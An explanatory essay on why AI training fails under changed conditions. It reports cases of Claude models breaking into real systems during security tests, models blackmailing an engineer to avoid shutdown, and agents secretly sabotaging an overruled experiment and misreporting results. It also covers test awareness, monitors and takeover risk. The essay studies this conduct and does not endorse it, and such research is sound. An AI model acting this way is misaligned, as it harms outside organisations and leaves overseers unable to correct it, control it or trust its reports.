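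Both versions faced the same new situations, so the situations alone can't explain the attacks. The training was designed to produce cheating, so the result shows that a faulty reward can lead to attacks, but not how often ordinary training does. In a similar simulation by Anthropic, a model trained to cheat attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's released models never did.

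### Attacks on real systems

The simulation resembled real events. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a secret on a fictional organisation's computer. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real company's database.

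Changed conditions help to explain this. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that decided its surroundings were fake was often right. Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models towards the same conclusion whenever they are unsure. That conclusion was wrong on the real internet, where actions that would have been harmless in a simulation harmed real organisations. Eating sugar similarly has a different effect when food is plentiful than when it is scarce.

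But Mythos 5 could recognise real systems. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by written reasoning that clearly treated evidence as coming from real systems.

The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan and added clearer signs that its target was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Telling the model outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one instead.

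If a mistaken belief had been the only cause, strong evidence against it should have made the model much more cautious. Anthropic concludes that the model reasoned in a biased way and was reckless, meaning it kept trying to complete its task even when this could do harm.

In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It hardly ever checked what limits applied, and in replays it acted against the company about 69% of the time. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the user stopped the behaviour completely.

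Such behaviour can also occur when internet access is intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute chose to give Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

The evidence that training rewarded recklessness is mixed. Faults in some training tasks made the intended solution impossible. Models sometimes responded by guessing passwords or making up data, and justified this by saying that the website was only a simulation. This happened in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes. Within the affected group of tasks, the rate fell from about 0.65% of episodes early in training to 0.14% late in training. It should have risen if training had consistently rewarded the behavior.

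Anthropic found no single root cause, but it did identify a gap in Mythos 5's training. It had prepared impossible tasks that rewarded a model for accepting failure, but left them out, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. Researchers later resumed training from a midway point with a wider range of such tasks added. They rated biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The average was 5.2 at the midway point, 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5, and 2.8 in the version with the added tasks.

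The shift in conditions and training both contributed to these incidents. The shift explains why the actions did real damage and partly explains why the model misjudged its surroundings. It doesn't explain why the model continued after acknowledging that the target might be real. Training clearly failed to remove that recklessness, but it is uncertain how much training had rewarded it.

Newer models did better but didn't eliminate the problem. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates don't predict ordinary behaviour, because another AI was trying to provoke each model. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did severe harm, it had also correctly said that its surroundings were fake.

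### Teaching reasons along with actions

The best evidence that good behaviour can carry over to new conditions comes from Anthropic's attempts to repair an earlier failure. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training had rewarded such behaviour or had merely failed to cover it, and concluded that the failure came mainly from the shift to conditions that training had covered poorly. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations, while the tests asked a model to act on its own with tools. Continuing the safety training reduced misbehaviour in the tests, which would be surprising if that training had caused it.

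They first tried to fix the misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like the tests. This helped less than they expected, but examples in which the AI also explained its values worked far better. The table gives the average misbehaviour rate across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Misbehaviour |
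|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, with ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to people facing dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result matters most for distribution shift. In those examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. It had no tools and no chance to misbehave in the way the tests allowed. Yet training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests.

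The result depended on the content of the advice as well as the subject of the conversations. A model rewrote each piece of advice to better fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. A likely explanation is that training on reasons rules out proxies that are consistent with the actions alone. An AI that declines to blackmail someone might have learned only to avoid mentioning affairs, but a good explanation of why blackmail is wrong also applies to threats and forged records.

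The advice also improved behaviour on a broader set of tests, while training on dilemmas close to the original tests was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which learned from such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't learned from them.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried changing a model's expectations of AIs before training it to hold conversations. They trained it on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large collection of such text reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one set of tests. In other experiments, models trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage throughout later reinforcement learning.

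This is good support for Pope's hope that an AI can use concepts from human writing to learn the intended goal. But the later reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it didn't test whether good values persist through training that rewards cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to prevent cheating in that case. In a follow-up to the blackmail tests, Anthropic also found AI agents altering records and hiding changes to code in other simulated workplaces.

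### Principles and conflicting examples

It is hard to know exactly which proxies a model might have learned in the blackmail experiments. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) avoided this difficulty by inventing a world with two possible goals for models that assigned crews to trading ships. One goal was to follow a charter, which shares out work by rules about skill, recent jobs and waiting time, and never mentions cost. The other was to choose the cheapest crew.

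The training had two main steps.

1. A model read up to a billion tokens of documents about AI dispatchers. For some models the dispatchers in the documents followed the charter, and for others they minimised cost.
2. The model then learned from 8,192 examples in which both goals led to the same choice.

The researchers tested the models on cases where the goals led to different choices. After training on 190 million tokens of documents, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if the documents had favoured the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if they had favoured low costs. The examples couldn't favour either goal, so the difference must have come from the documents. Written principles can therefore change a network's inductive bias.

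Then the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the cheapest crew was the right answer and the crew prescribed by the charter was wrong. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still recite the charter, and its answers favored following rules over making a profit about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to the model would have noticed little difference.

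The training examples caused this failure, not the shift in conditions. As in CoinRun, a few cases that distinguished the intended goal from a proxy strongly affected what the model learned, but such cases help only if the trainer scores them correctly. Commercial models are trained on many tasks, and some of these are likely to reward a proxy by mistake.

A further experiment removed that fault by making every example follow the charter, even where another crew was cheaper, but the examples used only five of the charter's seven clauses. The models learned those five fully but followed the other two inconsistently, although the documents had described them. The documents raised the rate of following those two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses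 with descriptions. Nothing in this training rewarded breaking the two clauses, so the models failed because the examples left them out and the documents only partly made up for it.

The same researchers compared supervised examples with reinforcement learning, using cases where both goals led to the same choice. With supervised examples, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points in the model they used. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the documents raised it by only 8 points. Sparser feedback may be part of the reason, but the model was also learning from its own attempts instead of someone else's answers. When a version of the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

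Baines and colleagues mention OpenAI work in which the effects of such documents also tended to disappear when models were later trained to reason, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the effects last. The choice of rewards may explain why the effects were also weak after reinforcement learning in the ship experiments. Anthropic rewarded behaviour that agreed with its documents, while training on the ship tasks used only cases where both goals led to the same choice. Baines and colleagues also used smaller models, ran most conditions only once, and expect that leading companies have better methods than the public ones they followed.

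## Can training cover the conditions an AI will meet in use?

Training can cover many of the conditions an AI will meet in use, but some of the most dangerous ones are hard to stage beforehand, and failures in them are hard to correct afterwards. Natural selection could not test Stone Age humans in a world with supermarkets and the pill before that world existed, or change a person's drives halfway through life. Developers can do some testing in advance and some correction afterwards, so a changed environment could have triggered the human departure from inclusive fitness without causing the same trouble for a directly trained AI.

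### MacAskill's list of differences

MacAskill agrees that evolution shows why a system may stop doing what its training rewarded once conditions change. He denies that it shows how hard the problem is to solve, because evolution was not an attempt to produce creatures that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar environments. He says developers will attempt the equivalent, and he lists several advantages they have.

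- They can watch an AI in a very wide range of environments, including ones they choose because the AI is likely to fail there.
- They can shape an individual mind throughout training, while selection could only pick among genomes that varied at random.
- They can use interpretability tools, which give a partial view of what is happening inside a network.
- They can train against a general desire to reproduce or gain power, which selection strongly rewarded.

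Ambition often helped our ancestors leave descendants, so judging by humans may lead us to overestimate how much a trained mind will want power. Developers still have to avoid accidentally rewarding that desire, as they might if an agent scores higher by taking control of more computers.

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that this list misses most of the argument. On his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution only to show that training and preferences are linked in complicated ways. Their stronger conclusion also requires that some of these complications are very hard to find or fix. A fault might appear only after an AI has deliberated and learned for a long time, reflected on and revised its values, or built new AIs.

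People can also change through reflection. Someone who grew up eating meat may read philosophy at 30 and give it up, and nobody could have predicted this by watching them eat as a child. Varied tests and interpretability tools help developers find faults an AI already has, but they may not reveal one that will form only after long reflection.

Another reader objected that Gillen's version is more careful than the book, which doesn't explain what happens when developers examine a half-trained model and adjust it. That is a fair criticism of the book, but it doesn't answer Gillen's argument. There is little direct evidence about what long reflection does to an AI's values. The closest comes from the security tests in which Claude models attacked real systems. Anthropic reports that those runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and that it saw no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its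 checks before release. Some faults seem to escape ordinary testing, though these may not have come from reflection.

### Breeding instead of natural selection

In 2022 Christiano suggested that animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers deliberately shape what they train. He thought that if breeders had selected people for friendliness and accepting correction, people would quite likely show both traits across the range of situations they now face. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might work until people were far more capable than they are now. He also thought breeding for docility would be much easier than breeding for one precise and complicated goal.

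According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, dogs have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. But the essay also says that a superintelligent dog might replace us with owners who loved it and played with it more. A dog's fondness for attentive owners therefore serves human interests only as long as it can't get better owners than humans.

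Breeders also get traits they never wanted. A MIRI employee gave the example of pugs, which people bred for their looks but which struggle to breathe. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so there was no selection pressure to make them less visible to animals that can. Similarly, training may leave an AI with traits that nobody checked and that matter only later. A critic of this argument replied that networks tend to learn simple rules that fit their data, so the real difficulty is knowing which data to give them. That is more exact, and it makes the coverage of the training data even more important.

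A more serious objection is that breeding leaves out the last stage of human history, when people went from having few options to having an enormous number. Dogs, for example, have never had the chance to take control from their owners. An AI might go from answering questions to having a real chance of taking power, and developers can't safely recreate that change beforehand. They could give the AI power in small steps, but a disloyal AI may wait until it has enough to take over. They could also try to convince the AI that it had already taken power, but it might not believe them.

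Christiano is now very worried himself. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything. In the interview, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. This view is compatible with his preference for the breeding comparison, which assumed careful breeders. He expects the risk to be significantly higher if developers proceed at full speed without precautions.

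### Widening the training conditions

The most direct remedy is to put more distinguishing cases into training. Developers have to think of these cases or find them automatically, as the maze researchers did with minimax regret, and then score them correctly. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that good behaviour has to carry over to situations that training left out and to different scaffolds, the software that lets a language model act as an agent.

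Fairly crude variety can help with both. Kutasov and colleagues took training conversations in which people made harmful requests, and added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions. With these additions, the model improved slightly faster on tests in which it acted alone, even though the tools were never useful and a person was always present in the training conversations. *SIGMA* (2026) describes training on single exchanges about ethical dilemmas, then testing agents on longer tasks. On a test of harmful behaviour by agents, the average score fell from 22.6 to 14.8 after supervised training and to 14.9 after reinforcement learning, with no loss of performance on harmless tasks. Supervised training had no clear advantage on this test, although it gives far denser feedback.

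Developers also have to avoid training on the tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this can remove the visible misbehaviour without much reducing the underlying problem, leaving developers less able to detect it.

Good results in one setting may not extend to another. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the blackmail tests and similar ones. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then tested it in a new simulated workplace, where an AI agent had objected to an experiment and its team leader had overruled it. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. In one, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. The researchers had searched for scenarios that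 would produce such failures, partly by trying them on these two models, so the rates don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

Widening training doesn't help with conditions that developers can't stage convincingly. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can tell when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour. Suppose an AI has learned to behave well only when it might be under test. A staged opportunity to misbehave distinguishes this proxy goal from real good behaviour only if the AI thinks the opportunity is real. If developers stage 10,000 opportunities and the AI is fooled by 1% of them, they get

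10,000 × 0.01 = 100

distinguishing cases. If a more capable successor is fooled by only one in 10,000, they get a single case from the same amount of work.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The sample is too small to show much, but a model's suspicions may make test results hard to interpret even when they don't make the model look safer than it is. The newer Claude models that did severe harm in simulated attacks had all correctly said their surroundings were fake, so nobody knows what they would have done on the real internet.

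Small-scale tests can also mislead. In the ship experiments, Baines and colleagues varied the price difference between the crew the charter prescribed and the cheapest crew. Models whose training examples never conflicted with the charter followed it at much the same rate as the difference grew. A model trained with 2% of its examples favouring the cheapest crew followed the charter much less often when doing so was expensive. A developer who tested that model only with small price differences would have overestimated how often it would follow the charter when the difference was large.

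### Feedback after deployment

Developers don't have to anticipate everything if they can keep correcting an AI once people are using it. Barnett and colleagues argue that cars, planes and electricity became safer through this kind of correction. They say OpenAI's models also became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released models, watched for problems and fixed those problems in later versions.

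Developers can even return an AI to an earlier version of itself, which nobody can do with a person who has acquired a taste for ice cream. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed during training that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from a version that hadn't learned the habit.

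Someone has to notice a failure before it can be corrected, though. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of security tests for attacks on real systems and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from a test the previous January, because the original search had missed a set of records. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. In Christiano's formula, the limit on the loss that retraining allows is proportional to the delay before correction. Finding a failure after seven months instead of one week therefore makes the limit about 30 times as high.

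Later feedback also can't undo the harm. Retraining Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious software from other people's systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think this problem becomes fatal at some point. They divide AI development into the periods before and after AI becomes able to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals. Developers can test their methods only in the earlier period, but the methods have to work on the first attempt in the later one.

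Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect such a sharp division. Microsoft is hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage in which developers can still see and fix problems. This is a good reason to expect some useful warnings. But failures at that stage may not resemble those of an AI that could take over the world, which is the difficulty Gillen raises.

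The middle stage could also be short. Christiano told Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. If developers took seven months to discover each failure, a year would leave time for only one full round of correction. Slower development would therefore make feedback after deployment more useful, even if training methods stayed the same.

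### Stopping to ask for guidance

An AI that recognised an unfamiliar situation could stop and ask someone what to do before causing harm. It would also have to care enough to stop, and be able to reach a person who knew the right answer.

In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model spent a long time checking whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was in a copy of the whole internet. It later realised its mistake and immediately stopped its attack. But when Anthropic replayed the run from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so its stopping may have been luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into other organisations' systems. Developers can fix that particular problem by giving every agent a way to stop.

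Clear limits also help. When Anthropic replayed Claude Opus 4.7's attack with added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic now asks outside testers to tell a model that it should not use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the tester is wrong about the access.

Developers can also have a separate system watch for danger. Anthropic built one that blocks an agent's attempt to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. When researchers later tested it on the incidents, it reliably caught the behaviour. Another set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as fake.

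A monitor for unfamiliar situations will not reliably catch a familiar situation with a new result, such as flattery that feeds a user's delusions. Even when an AI stops to ask for guidance, the guidance may be wrong. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked for a failing company's founder, who wanted to hide a payment to himself. The agent sent misleading notices to 11 investors, although the company's files contained a lawyer's instruction to wait. Asking the user would not have helped, because the user was committing the fraud.

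Feedback in training can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. In spring 2026 Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its reinforcement learning tasks, and withdrew those tasks until it had fixed them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms. A reward meant to encourage honesty had trained Claude Mythos Preview to add too many disclaimers. Presumably disclaimers had been a fair sign of honesty until a model started producing them for the reward.

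### When more feedback helps

More frequent feedback doesn't by itself protect an AI from a change of conditions. Direct feedback helps if it covers cases that distinguish the intended goal from other goals before conditions change, or if it continues after the change, provided that the scores are correct and arrive before an irreversible mistake. This conclusion is much narrower than the claim that direct training would not have helped because the environment caused humans to depart from inclusive fitness.

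A simple model shows how frequency, coverage and accuracy combine. Suppose a learner acts N times and a trainer scores a share d of those actions. A share α of the scored actions are distinguishing cases, and the trainer scores a share c of these correctly. A correct score puts the intended goal one point ahead of the proxy goal, a wrong score puts the proxy one point ahead, and every other case is a tie. The intended goal then finishes ahead by

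N × d × α × (2c − 1)

points. The table gives the result for a million actions.

| Share of actions scored (d) | Share that are distinguishing (α) | Share of those scored correctly (c) | Lead of the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1% | 10% | 90% | 800 |
| 1% | 100% | 90% | 8,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 40% | −200 |
| 100% | 10% | 40% | −20,000 |

Scoring only one action in a hundred can be enough to reinforce the intended goal over a proxy, if the two goals call for different actions in some of the scored cases. Feedback after conditions change can be especially informative, because the goals may then call for different actions in nearly every case. But if most of the scores in those cases are wrong, more frequent feedback strengthens the proxy goal.

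Real networks may be more sensitive to wrong scores than the simple model is. In another version of the ship experiment by Baines and colleagues, a tenth of the examples favoured the charter, a tenth favoured the cheapest crew, and the rest fitted both. In the simple model, the conflicting examples would cancel out and the network would keep whatever goal it had learned from its documents. In the experiment, they weakened that goal, whether the documents had taught the network to follow the charter or to keep costs down.
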